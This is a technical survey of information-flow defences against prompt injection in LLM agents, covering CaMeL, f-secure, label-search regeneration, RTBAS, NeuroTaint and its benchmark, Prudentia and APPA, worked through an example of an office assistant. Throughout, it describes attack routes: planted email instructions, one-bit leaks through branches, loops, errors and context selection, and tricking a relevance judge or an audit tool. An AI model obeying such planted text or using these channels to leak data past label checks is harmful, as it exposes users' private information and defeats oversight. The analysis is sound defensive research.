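A planner with hidden variables still chooses each tool call after the previous one has returned, so the software has to control how much of each result the planner sees. Alternatively, the model can write the whole plan at the start, as a short program based on the user's request alone. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks labels on its variables instead of on a growing context. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works this way.

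### How CaMeL runs a plan

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL's planning model turns this request into a program of three calls, written in a restricted form of Python, a language LLMs already write well. The first call fetches the email, the second has a quarantined model extract an address from it, and the third sends the reminder to that address.

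A custom interpreter parses the program into a tree of expressions and evaluates them one by one. For each value, it records which other values it came from. These records form a dependency graph, which in this example leads from the recipient's address back to the email. Each value also has tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it.

At each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags and dependencies against the tool's policy. In Willison's example, the policy always allows reading email but allows sending only to trusted recipients. The recipient's address came from an email, so it is untrusted. CaMeL therefore asks the user for approval unless the address is already on a list of known contacts.

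Even without policies, a fixed program limits what an attacker can do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this limit control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can make only the tool calls set out in a plan based on trusted information. Data from an email may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. Policies are still necessary because an attacker who can't change the steps may be able to change the data those steps use, such as Bob's address.

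The design also helps with privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails. Willison notes that a smaller model on the user's own machine could handle the quarantined queries, since extracting data is probably easier than writing a plan.

### The inbox as a program

Suppose Alex asks the assistant to reply to Priya's latest email, reply to Marco's with any relevant information from Priya's, and summarise the newest email from outside the company. He has forgotten that Marco is not allowed to see the sales figures. The following is a simplified program for this request, using addresses that Alex supplied.

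```
priya_mail = latest_email(sender="priya@company.com")
marco_mail = latest_email(sender="marco@company.com")
outside_mail = latest_external_email()

reply = query_quarantined_llm("Draft a reply", priya_mail)
send_email(recipient="priya@company.com", body=reply)

answer = query_quarantined_llm("Answer the first email using the second",
                               marco_mail, priya_mail)
send_email(recipient="marco@company.com", body=answer)

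summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise this email", outside_mail)
show_to_user(summary)
```

If the company trusts mail between colleagues, the variables have these labels:

| Variable | Computed from | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| priya_mail | Mail server | T | {Alex, Priya} |
| marco_mail | Mail server | T | {Alex, Marco} |
| outside_mail | Mail server | U | {Alex, the outsider} |
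| reply | priya_mail | T | {Alex, Priya} |
| answer | marco_mail, priya_mail | T | {Alex} |
| summary | outside_mail | U | {Alex, the outsider} |

The reply to Priya passes both the integrity rule and the readers rule, although the program has already fetched the outsider's email. With the basic planner, fetching that email would have blocked every later message. The answer to Marco fails the readers rule because it uses Priya's email. If the program had used only Marco's email, the answer would have had the readers {Alex, Marco} and the interpreter would have sent it.

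The planted instruction can still corrupt the summary, but it can't forward Priya's email, because no line of the program does that.

### Strict mode

In its normal mode, CaMeL tracks the data that goes into a value but not the conditions that determine whether a line runs. The following two lines show the difference:

```
if query_quarantined_llm("Did sales miss their target?", priya_mail, output=bool):
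    send_email(recipient="marco@company.com", body="I can't make lunch today")
```

The message is fixed text that anyone may read, so the call passes the readers rule. But as with Alex's chat status, anyone who knows about the condition can infer from the message that sales missed their target. In strict mode, values computed inside a branch or loop also inherit the label of its condition. The message's reader list is then {Alex, Priya}, so the interpreter doesn't send it to Marco.

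Strict mode would block the same message if the question were whether Priya's email needs a reply today. That answer reveals nothing about sales, but it has the same label because it comes from the same email. Integrity labels cause similar problems. If Alex asks for a calendar entry whenever an email contains a meeting request, an outsider's request makes the entry untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted arguments blocks it even though Alex asked for it.

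An attacker can exploit normal mode. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a plan that asks a quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so every call passes the check. But a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. The paper leaves analyzing strict mode to future work, so it doesn't establish that strict mode closes this channel.

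Loops can reveal more than branches. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that fetches the same harmless web address a secret number of times. Anyone with the site's access logs can count the requests and learn the number. The paper suggests switching to strict mode for any loop whose length depends on a secret, and then blocking calls that change anything or asking the user to confirm them. It also suggests combining the requests into one, or capping the number of repetitions. With a cap of 100, the count has only 101 possible values, including zero, so one such loop reveals less than seven bits.

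Errors can also leak information, because an observer may notice that a program stopped before its next public action. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's strict mode covers the error cases that CaMeL's developers presented. The developers also analysed a timing leak that requires a clock, which the interpreter doesn't provide. Covering errors can hinder ordinary work. If a line that reads secret data might fail, every later line runs only if that line succeeds, so a fully cautious tracker has to restrict all the later lines.

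If the software labels only the values computed inside a branch, skipping the branch can also leak information. For example, a program might set Alex's status to "free", change it to "busy" if sales missed their target, and then publish it. If sales missed the target, "busy" inherits the secret label and the check blocks the post. If sales met the target, the program skips the branch, "free" keeps its public label, and the post reveals that the target was met. To prevent this, the software has to account for what the skipped branch could have changed. That is easier when it has the complete program in advance, as in SPA, which checks data and control dependencies before any tool runs.

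### f-secure and its proof

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an earlier system, f-secure. A planner model writes the plan one step at a time, a rule-based executor carries out each step, and a security monitor controls what the planner sees. Each step names the tool or model to use, its input and its expected output. A result appears in the plan as a reference, such as "{Data_output:1}". Before the planner writes the next step, the monitor replaces the reference with the trusted parts of the result.

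In one test, the user wanted the agent to notify a manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. The inbox contained two budgets from colleagues, for $724 and $1,024, and an attacker's email with a planted instruction. The monitor passed the colleagues' emails to the planner and withheld the attacker's. The planner could therefore decide using trusted data, which CaMeL's planning model never receives.

Wu and colleagues claim that untrusted data cannot affect f-secure's plan at all. Let *Q₁* and *Q₂* be two sets of information that agree on everything trusted but may differ in everything else. For any request *q* and any plan π, the claim is that

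*Q₁* ≃ *Q₂* ⇒ Pr[π | *q*, *Q₁*] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q₂*],

where ≃ means that the trusted parts are the same. This is a form of non-interference for integrity, with the plan as the protected output. Using probabilities means that the model doesn't have to give the same output every time.

The proof goes through the plan step by step. The planner's input consists of the user's request, the earlier steps and the trusted results, which are all the same for *Q₁* and *Q₂*. The next step therefore has the same probability in both cases. The executor may use untrusted data to carry out that step, but the result is then untrusted too, so the monitor keeps it from the planner.

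Kolluri and colleagues object that, despite this proof, f-secure's practical form allows implicit flows to taint its plans. Costa and colleagues had made the same objection in 2025. Neither paper identifies the flow, but f-secure's published design has at least two places where one could occur.

The first is a failed step, which the monitor discards before having the planner write another. An attacker who can make a step fail, perhaps with a malformed file, can therefore change which steps end up in the plan, even if the planner never sees the file. The proof covers what the executor can write to the plan, but not whether a step succeeds.

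The second is the tool that joins two files. Its code returns a message reporting success or failure, and f-secure labels this message trusted even if one of the files isn't. A file that the tool cannot decode as text would trigger the failure message, so whoever wrote the file could choose which message the planner reads. This is much less dangerous than letting the planner read a planted instruction, since the attacker controls only one bit, but it contradicts the claim that untrusted data has no effect on the plan.

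f-secure also has more limited checks than CaMeL. Girrens and Wang point out that it doesn't check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call. Like the Dual LLM pattern, it could therefore send a file to an address taken from an outsider's email. f-secure has no confidentiality labels either, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from giving Marco the sales figures.

On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks, f-secure reduced the success rate to zero with all four models tested. Without it, the standard attacks succeeded in 17.4% to 51.6% of cases, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result untrusted in this test, so the planner saw none of the attacks. For ordinary tasks, they labelled every tool result trusted, and f-secure mostly matched or outperformed an undefended agent. These tests don't measure how many tasks f-secure can complete when the monitor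 withholds data that the planner would normally use.

### Tracking in code and in a context

Each value in a program has a label based only on its own inputs, unlike in a context. Priya's address in the inbox program stays trusted because the model wrote it before the agent read any email. If the basic planner wrote the same address after reading the outsider's message, the software would have to label it untrusted.

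The extra precision is lost at each call to a quarantined model, because the model's answer takes the labels of its whole prompt. In the inbox program, the answer to Marco has the label {Alex} even if the model did not use Priya's email.

FIDES is similarly precise for data in hidden variables until the next action depends on that data. If the planner then inspects an answer, this affects the labels of all its later calls. A program can instead use the same answer as the condition of one branch, and later lines outside that branch don't automatically inherit the answer's label.

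Normal mode gives up some protection for this precision. An outsider's email could determine whether a program makes a payment, and the call would still pass a check on its arguments if the account number and amount were trusted. With the basic planner, the untrusted email would taint the choice of tool, and the integrity rule would block the payment. Strict mode restores this protection inside the branch.

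Strict mode can also bring back label creep. If a program loops over Alex's inbox and the list of emails has the joined label of its contents, everything inside the loop inherits (U, {Alex}), and both rules block every reply. The developer can avoid this by labelling the list separately from the emails in it. A reply to Priya inside the loop is then subject only to the restrictions on her own email.

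### What a fixed plan cannot do

Tool results can't change the text of CaMeL's program, but they can determine which path it takes, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain. Kolluri and colleagues' claim that the plan cannot depend on tool results is therefore true only of the text. A fixed program can complete some data-dependent tasks. For example, it can use an "if" statement to create a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. The model has to anticipate each case and write a branch for it.

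A model can't plan every step in advance when the data could require almost any action. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. One task might be to book a train and another to correct a spreadsheet, but the model doesn't know this when it writes the program. The same problem arises when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, or to investigate a fault where each finding determines what to check next.

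Alex's original request, to deal with his unanswered emails, falls between these cases. A program could have a quarantined model sort each email in the inbox into "reply", "meeting" or "other", run a prepared branch for the first two, and leave the rest for Alex. But if Priya asked him to compare her figures with last year's spreadsheet, the program would have no step for finding the spreadsheet, though a planner that had read her email could easily find it.

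A fixed plan can also fail because the model guessed wrongly about the data, such as the format of a date. Showing the model the error lets it write a new program, but the error may depend on untrusted or secret data. That data could then influence the plan again, much as it can through a failed step in f-secure or a blocked attempt in CaMeL's retry loop.

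## Estimating which inputs shaped an output

Hidden variables and fixed plans reduce label creep by controlling what the model reads. An agent can also let the model read everything and then estimate which inputs the answer depended on. If Alex's assistant has read all three emails but needed only Priya's to write a reply, the reply could take only her email's label. The cautious rule would join all three labels and block the reply. These estimates are sometimes wrong, so the software must limit the harm from mistakes.

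### Looking for a smaller context

Siddiqui and colleagues test whether the model would have given nearly the same answer without its most restricted inputs. Let *C* be the set of documents in the context, *x* the prompt and *y* the model's answer. For a candidate label *L′*, the software keeps only the documents at or below that label:

*C*|*L′* = {*c* ∈ *C* : label(*c*) ⊑ *L′*}.

It then measures how predictable the original answer is from those documents alone. The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. For an answer whose *n* tokens have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

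PPL = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If the model was certain of every token, the perplexity is 1, and if every token had probability ½, it is 2. The candidate label passes if

PPL(*y* | *x*, *C*|*L′*) − PPL(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

Suppose Alex's assistant fetches all three emails in one call, so each keeps its label from the mailbox, and then drafts a reply to Priya about her figures. The join of all the labels is (U, {Alex}). The search tries more permissive labels:

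| Candidate label | What the model still sees | Is the draft still likely? |
|---|---|---|
| T, {Alex} | Alex's instruction, Priya's email, Marco's email | Yes |
| T, {Alex, Priya} | Alex's instruction, Priya's email | Yes |
| T, {Alex, Marco} | Alex's instruction, Marco's email | No, because the figures are missing |
| U, {Alex, the outsider} | Alex's instruction, the outsider's email | No |
| T, everyone | Alex's instruction | No |

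The most permissive label that passes is (T, {Alex, Priya}). The software discards the draft and has the model write a new reply from Alex's instruction and Priya's email. The new reply gets that label, so both the integrity rule and the readers rule allow the assistant to send it to Priya.

The search starts from the full context's label and works towards more permissive ones, abandoning a branch when a label fails. If several labels pass and none ranks above another, the application has to choose. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds every minimal label if adding documents never makes the answer less likely. Real models don't always meet this condition, since an irrelevant document can make the answer less likely, so in practice the search may miss a better label.

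The amount of computation depends on the labels. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the software makes one check and generates one new answer. If every document has its own label and none ranks above another, the number of label combinations doubles with each added document.

The method can also raise an answer's trust level automatically. Suppose an untrusted web page recommends a command, and the university's IT administrator then confirms it. The answer no longer depends on the web page, so it becomes trusted. This is useful if the administrator checked the command, but the answer would also become trusted if a colleague pasted in a stranger's text without reading it.

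### Why the model has to write the answer again

Keeping the original answer and changing only its label would take less computation, but the answer's safety would then depend on the estimate, and perplexity can miss a small change with serious consequences. Suppose the assistant writes a 100-token message telling the accounts department which invoice to pay, and the outsider's email influenced only the token that identifies the invoice. That token had probability 1 with the email and 0.01 without it. Removing the email multiplies the perplexity of the whole message by 100^(1/100), or about 1.05, so a perplexity of 1.30 would rise to about 1.36. Siddiqui and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.2 in their test on agent conversations, so this message would pass even though the outsider had chosen the invoice.

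If the software only relabelled the message, the outsider's choice of invoice would go out labelled as trusted. Regeneration makes the model choose the invoice again without the outsider's email. Siddiqui and colleagues' safety argument depends on this step because the model writes the final text after seeing only documents at or below the text's label, whatever the search concluded. A planted instruction that misleads the search therefore can't put its own text into the answer.

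One test dataset paired reliable and unreliable news articles on similar topics and included 3,465 questions about them. For 647 of the questions, a perfect method could have given the answer a more permissive label. The search did so for 57% of these with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and for 39% with the 70-billion version. But among all the answers whose labels it relaxed, the search left out a necessary label in 23% of cases with the smaller model and 19% with the larger. Without regeneration, the labels on those answers would have been too permissive.

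The researchers also tested whether the search could find the right combination among many documents. They spread the birth dates and social security numbers of fictional people across documents with separate labels, then asked 64 questions, each with 14 documents in the context. Out of about 16,000 possible combinations, the search had to find every minimal one that could answer the question. It got the complete set right for 86% of questions with either model, including a small gain from an extra pruning step. When the researchers asked the models which documents they had used, the smaller model was right 1.6% of the time and the larger model 12.7%.

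The most agent-like test used 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. A more permissive label was possible in 20 of them. The label search found it in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, while asking the model found it in 9 and 16 cases respectively. The regenerated answers also matched the reference answers slightly better than the originals did, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant text to read. These are good results, but the models are old and each of the assistant's searches returned only two documents. The test doesn't show how the method would handle a long run with dozens of tool calls.

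### What the choice of context reveals

Regeneration limits which documents the model reads when it writes the final answer, but the software chose those documents using an earlier answer that drew on all of them. The choice can therefore reveal restricted data, and Siddiqui and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover this.

Suppose Alex tells the assistant to accept Marco's lunch invitation unless Priya's sales figures look bad. If the figures are good, the model drafts an acceptance. It would probably have written the same thing without Priya's email, so the search settles on the label {Alex, Marco}, and the regenerated acceptance goes out. If the figures are bad, the model drafts a refusal, which it would have been unlikely to write without them. The refusal keeps the label {Alex}, and the readers rule blocks it. Marco therefore gets an answer only when the figures are good. Although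 the model wrote that answer without seeing the figures, anyone who knows about Alex's instruction can infer whether they are good from whether the answer arrives.

This is another implicit flow, like the one through Alex's chat status. With two levels, the choice reveals at most one bit per answer, but these bits add up, as they do with a planner's yes-or-no questions.

The developer can close this channel by choosing the label before the model reads any restricted data. For every reply to Marco, the software would show the model only what Marco may read. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest skipping the search when the output's required label is already known. They also compare their method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level, with only the data allowed at that level. But Marco would then get an acceptance even when the figures are bad,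 which isn't what Alex asked for.

An outsider can also interfere without stealing anything, by filling an email with plausible but distracting claims. The full-context answer may then differ from anything the trusted documents support. If it does, a more permissive label cannot pass, and the answer stays untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues call this a degradation-of-service attack.

### RTBAS: choosing before the model acts

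An agent needs a new estimate at every step, so repeated searches could become slow. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that uses a single screening step instead. They estimate that Siddiqui and colleagues' search would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. That is true if the search has to test every combination of labels, but if the levels form a single ranking, it needs at most one check for each lower level.

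RTBAS divides the agent's history into labelled regions, such as one email or one field of an email. Each step then works as follows:

1. A screen picks the regions that seem relevant to the agent's next action.
2. The software joins their labels into a single label, ℓ.
3. It hides every region whose label is not at or below ℓ. A region that the screen considered irrelevant stays visible if its label allows.
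4. The model chooses the next tool call from the remaining text, and the call takes the label ℓ.
5. If the tool's policy doesn't accept ℓ, the agent asks the user for approval.
6. The software labels the tool's result with the join of ℓ and the tool's own label for that result.

Zhong and colleagues built two versions of the screen. The first uses another language model as a judge. The software puts numbered markers around each region and repeats the judge's instructions at the start and end of the prompt. The judge must answer with a tool call that lists the relevant regions, so the software can read the answer reliably.

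The other version measures attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. The main model first writes a trial message. A small open model then processes the history and the message, and the software estimates how much harder each word of the message would be to predict without each earlier token. The software summarises these scores for each region and uses a small neural network to decide whether the message depended on that region. The main model then writes its final message from the history that remains after masking.

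The small model is necessary because companies that sell access to large models usually don't reveal the models' attention weights. The screen therefore measures how a different model would have used the history. In a preliminary study, Zhong and colleagues compared scores from a very small model, OPT-125m, with 3,424 known relationships between inputs and tool calls. Of the inputs that a call did depend on, 14% scored below 0.2 when GPT-4o made the call, compared with 44% when Claude did. Most irrelevant inputs also scored below 0.2, so the scores were a much weaker signal of relevance for Claude's calls. The trained network was right for 81% of its test data.

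### How well the screens find dependencies

To test privacy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks for assistants that handled payments, flight bookings and shopping. Private data, such as a passport number or an old order, either was already in the conversation or came from a tool. The researchers decided by hand which tool calls would disclose private data and therefore needed approval.

| Method | Needless approval requests | Missed approval requests |
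|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
| Ask before every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| RTBAS with the judge | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with attention | 16.2% | 10.8% |

The percentages correspond to fractions of all 37 tasks, so the judge caused three needless requests and missed four necessary ones. (The paper's definitions swap the two kinds of error, but its discussion of the results uses them as this table does.) A missed request means that the agent went ahead without data it needed, for example by trying to book a flight without the credit card number. It doesn't mean that private data leaked, because RTBAS had hidden the data it considered irrelevant.

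In a harder test, the label on each tool call had to list exactly the right categories of private data. The judge's labels were right about 70% of the time. The attention screen's were right about 57% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% for the cautious rule of assuming that every call used all the private data. The attention screen did cause fewer needless requests than that rule, but its labels would often mislead Alex about what the assistant was about to disclose.

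The screens also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Zhong and colleagues think smaller models could eventually do the screening more cheaply, but in their early experiments, small local models performed poorly as general-purpose judges.

### Can an attacker choose what the model forgets?

Zhong and colleagues claim that a screen's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model still can't act on untrusted text under a trusted label. If the screen wrongly includes the outsider's email, the next call becomes untrusted, and Alex gets an unnecessary approval request. If it wrongly leaves the email out, the software hides the email from the model before the model acts.

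This protects against text the model reads, but an attacker could also benefit from hiding text from the model. Suppose Alex tells the assistant to confirm Friday's meeting with Marco unless anyone objects, and Priya has emailed Alex an objection. The judge reads the whole history, including the outsider's email, which contains an instruction to treat Priya's message as irrelevant. If the judge obeys, it selects only Alex's instruction and Marco's email, whose labels join to (T, {Alex, Marco}). The software then hides the outsider's email and Priya's objection, so the model sees no objection and confirms the meeting. Both rules allow the message.

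The confirmation contains nothing from the outsider, and the model wrote it without seeing his email. But he still caused the message by controlling what the model didn't see. Letting the judge read only trusted text would prevent this, but the judge would then have to decide whether an untrusted email matters without reading it. A developer could instead make some regions, such as objections from colleagues, impossible to hide, but every later message would then inherit their labels.

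How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. A wrongly confirmed meeting is easy to fix, but a payment sent because the agent didn't see a cancellation may not be. Zhong and colleagues' security tests used AgentDojo's attacks, which try to make the agent misuse its tools. They don't specifically target the screen, as an attacker who knew about the judge would.

### Auditing a run after it finishes

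*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from an agent's log after the run. It reports which untrusted source probably influenced which consequential action so that a person can investigate, but it doesn't block tool calls. It can also connect events in different sessions if its records are kept from one session to the next.

NeuroTaint first looks for a source's content in the arguments of a later call. It uses four methods, starting with the cheapest:

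1. It adds a random marker to a tool's result and checks whether the marker appears in a later call. This requires code that runs alongside the agent, even though the audit comes later.
2. It looks for text that the source and the call share in the same order, and flags the call if this makes up at least 15% of the shorter text.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and flags them if their similarity is at least 0.60. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the source.
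4. It splits a long source into chunks and compares each with the call, so that one planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long web page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the decision to make the call. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint treats that as evidence of influence. This can catch a planted instruction to forward mail, even if the text of the instruction does not appear in the forwarded messages.

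This method relies on the judge's prediction of what the agent would have done, and the judge also supplies the confidence score. When several sources could be responsible, NeuroTaint removes them one at a time. An attacker could exploit this by sending the same instruction in two emails. Removing either email leaves the other, so the judge could correctly predict each time that the agent would still have made the call, and NeuroTaint would attribute the call to neither. Siddiqui and colleagues' search is less vulnerable to this when it removes all the untrusted documents together.

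### TaintBench and its baseline

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to measure how well tools trace influence. The benchmark adapts a shared set of templates to 20 agent frameworks, with 20 scenarios for each. In half of the 400 scenarios, a source is supposed to influence a later action. In the rest, a source and an action may both appear but have no such connection. They ran each scenario five times and counted a detection if at least three runs produced one. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases detected.

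| Method | Real cases detected, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| The paper's FIDES baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 200 | 200 | 0.667 |

The baseline did worse than a rule that ignores the data, as the arithmetic in the last row shows. This is surprising for FIDES because, in Costa and colleagues' loop, every call the model makes after reading untrusted data becomes untrusted. FIDES should therefore produce many false alarms but miss few real cases within a session, provided the sources are labeled correctly.

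Cai and colleagues describe their baseline as a rule that checks for known paths between source and sink tools. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an attacker's website. They say FIDES misses this attack because the search result changed only the choice of tool. But FIDES labels that choice too, so its integrity rule would have blocked the call if the planner had read the search result.

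The results for individual frameworks also suggest a problem with the baseline. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, including Google's Agent Development Kit. It raised no false alarms on AutoGen and LangGraph, but on 12 others it flagged eight of the ten scenarios that had no connection. Since all the frameworks use the same templates, these differences probably come from how the researchers connected the rule to each framework's tools. TaintBench therefore shows that NeuroTaint traces influence much more precisely than a simple path rule, but it doesn't show how NeuroTaint compares with FIDES's own label tracking. NeuroTaint and the baseline had almost identical scores on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that test whether an action is unsafe.

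NeuroTaint's result also needs caution. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action merely shared a topic with an untrusted source. In an office, many emails are about the same project, so a check based on similarity could raise far more false alarms than the overall score suggests. The setup also used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60 for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If these policies covered the scenarios without a connection, NeuroTaint required more similarity before flagging an action in the very scenarios where any flag would be a false alarm. Alex's company couldn't adjust the threshold this way because it wouldn't know in advance which runs were safe.

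The benchmark labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, even if the agent didn't do it in a particular run. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini, to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stronger model refusing the attack before it reached a consequential action. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be runs with no influence to find.

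Misses matter more for NeuroTaint than for RTBAS or Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because NeuroTaint has no regeneration step to limit the damage. If an audit misses a planted instruction, nobody looks at that run. A false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time, so an auditor should usually accept more false alarms to catch more real cases. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit auditing. Using NeuroTaint's estimates to remove labels would be even riskier, because each miss could allow a payment or a leak.

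### Influence does not settle permission

Some recent guardrails use influence to detect attacks directly. For example, *AttriGuard* (2026) looks for tool calls that depended more on untrusted results than the user's task justifies. It is hard to decide how much influence a task justifies, because agents often need outside information to do what the user asked.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) tested this difficulty with 24 matched cases. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either the user provides her account number or a legitimate tool looks it up. The transfer is the same in both versions, and the user has authorised it. The researchers used a reconstruction of a guardrail called CausalArmor to measure how much support the call received from the user's request compared with outside text. Getting a value from the tool instead of the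 user made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than changing the recipient to someone the user hadn't authorised.

AttriGuard had a similar problem in tests. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matching unauthorised ones, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Label tracking should count the account number as an influence, because the agent couldn't make the transfer without it. Whether the transfer is acceptable depends on the number's label and the payment policy, which might allow a number from the bank's own records but not one from an outsider's email.

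Better estimates can remove labels that an action doesn't need, but they can't help when the action depends on restricted data. If Alex asks the assistant to pay the invoice in the outsider's email, the assistant has to take the amount and account number from that email, so even a perfect estimator would label the payment untrusted.

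## Planning around a tainted context and recovering from it

A payment based on the outsider's invoice has to stay untrusted, but the agent can choose what to finish before it reads the invoice. For example, Alex's assistant could thank Priya first, while its context is still trusted. FIDES doesn't tell its planner about the policies, so the planner gets no sign that it chose the wrong order until a call fails.

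### Telling the planner the rules

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, puts the rules in the planner's prompt. Each tool's description states whether the tool requires a trusted context, and the instructions explain that revealing a hidden variable can taint the context for the rest of the run.

The planner first calls a plan tool and lists the calls it expects to make and their policies. Before revealing a variable, it must update the plan to explain why it can't pass the variable on by name or query a quarantined model instead, and to list the later calls that would need a trusted context. The planner is instructed to make as many of those calls as it can before revealing the variable. The plan tool acknowledges the plan without checking it. Its purpose is to make the model work through the consequences before it acts.

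When the planner reveals a variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user does, the software relabels them as trusted and the context stays trusted. If the planner reveals the variable without endorsement, the context becomes permanently untrusted. Prudentia then reveals all the other variables too, because hiding them would no longer reduce the number of approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential call. Endorsement lets the user answer one question instead of approving ten calls, and the agent then completes the list alone. In general, endorsement interrupts the user once, while approval interrupts them for each consequential call that follows. The planner's instructions are therefore to ask for endorsement if it expects more than one such call, and otherwise to go ahead without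 it.

In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Neither request needed a consequential call, so the planner revealed the appointment descriptions without endorsement and finished without interrupting the user. But an instruction planted in an appointment could have made the planner give the user a harmful link, and no policy check would have stopped it.

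### What an endorsement covers

An approval covers one call, while an endorsement covers everything the planner does because of the endorsed text. If the ninth item on Alex's list says to send the sales figures to an outside address, and he endorses the list without noticing, the integrity rule won't stop that call. The readers rule wouldn't stop it either in Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, because they used Costa and colleagues' looser email policy, which waives that rule in a trusted context.

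With separate approvals, Alex would see the ninth call on its own, though by then he might be approving requests without reading them. Endorsement suits a text short enough for him to read in full, but approving each call is safer for a long attachment. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that an attacker could manipulate what the approval screen shows, and leave its design to future work.

Prudentia has no equivalent request for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues considered adding one but decided against it because whether private data may leave depends too much on the situation. For example, Alex might let his manager see a draft containing Priya's figures but not want Marco to see it. Lowering the draft's secrecy would let the agent send it to either of them, whereas approving individual calls lets Alex allow the message to his manager and refuse the one to Marco.

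### Why the planner can know the rules

Prudentia doesn't change how FIDES tracks labels or checks calls. The planner's interpretation of the rules affects only which calls it requests. Even if it treats an untrusted context as trusted, or writes a misleading plan, the check still uses the label the software recorded.

The same is true if an attacker takes over the planner through an email. An attacker who knows every rule can choose the order of the calls, but a consequential call from an untrusted context still goes to Alex for approval. The planner also can't restore trust by asking him to endorse a different email, because the text that tainted the context is still there and still counts in the join. The attacker can make the planner waste time or ask needless questions, but could do that even if the planner didn't know the rules.

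### Refusals that come with a way forward

Prudentia's planner has to work out how to avoid refusals on its own. In most failed runs of Prudentia and the agents compared with it, the agent kept trying calls that the policy had blocked. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, returns a list of possible remedies with each refusal. They use "recoverable" to mean that a blocked call can become permissible through steps the operator has registered in advance. APPA can't undo an action that has already happened.

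APPA checks each call twice. Before the tool runs, it checks the call against *c* ⊔ *d*, the label the context would have afterwards, where *c* is the current context label and *d* is the label declared for the tool's result. This matters for tools that read and send in a single step. One test tool reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent hasn't read anything secret yet, so a check against *c* alone would allow the call. After a tool runs, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the context, in case the declaration was wrong.

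The early check also warns the agent about restrictions it is about to acquire. Suppose an agent has to read a customer's ticket from an internal database, file a public bug report and email someone outside the company. Reading the ticket would limit the context to internal readers, so APPA pauses the call and offers the agent a choice:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | The agent reads the ticket but can no longer file the public report |
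| Use a child branch | A temporary copy of the agent reads the ticket and returns only a checked result |
| Transform the ticket | Registered code removes the private details, and the agent reads what remains |

If the agent accepts the restriction, it can still ask an authority for a ruling that permits the outside email. Other refusals have different remedies. When a company requires the agent to log a legal clearance before emailing contract terms, the agent can log the clearance and try again. If a rule allows only one release announcement and the agent has already sent it, sending another requires an exception.

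Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data never clears a refusal based on labels. If Marco isn't among the permitted readers of *c*, he isn't among those of *c* ⊔ ℓ either, whatever the agent reads next. They also prove that APPA's search finds a remedy whenever the registered steps contain one, and otherwise stops, because there are only finitely many combinations of labels, completed steps and unmet requirements to search. But APPA can't find a remedy that the operator hasn't registered, such as asking a colleague to change who may read a file.

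### Exceptions for a single call

An authority in APPA can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. The operator limits what each one may approve. A ruling is much narrower than an endorsement in Prudentia, because it applies to one exact call, including its recipient and text, and doesn't change any labels. If Alex's manager permits one message with the figures to Marco, the assistant can't use that ruling to send a second message or to write to someone else.

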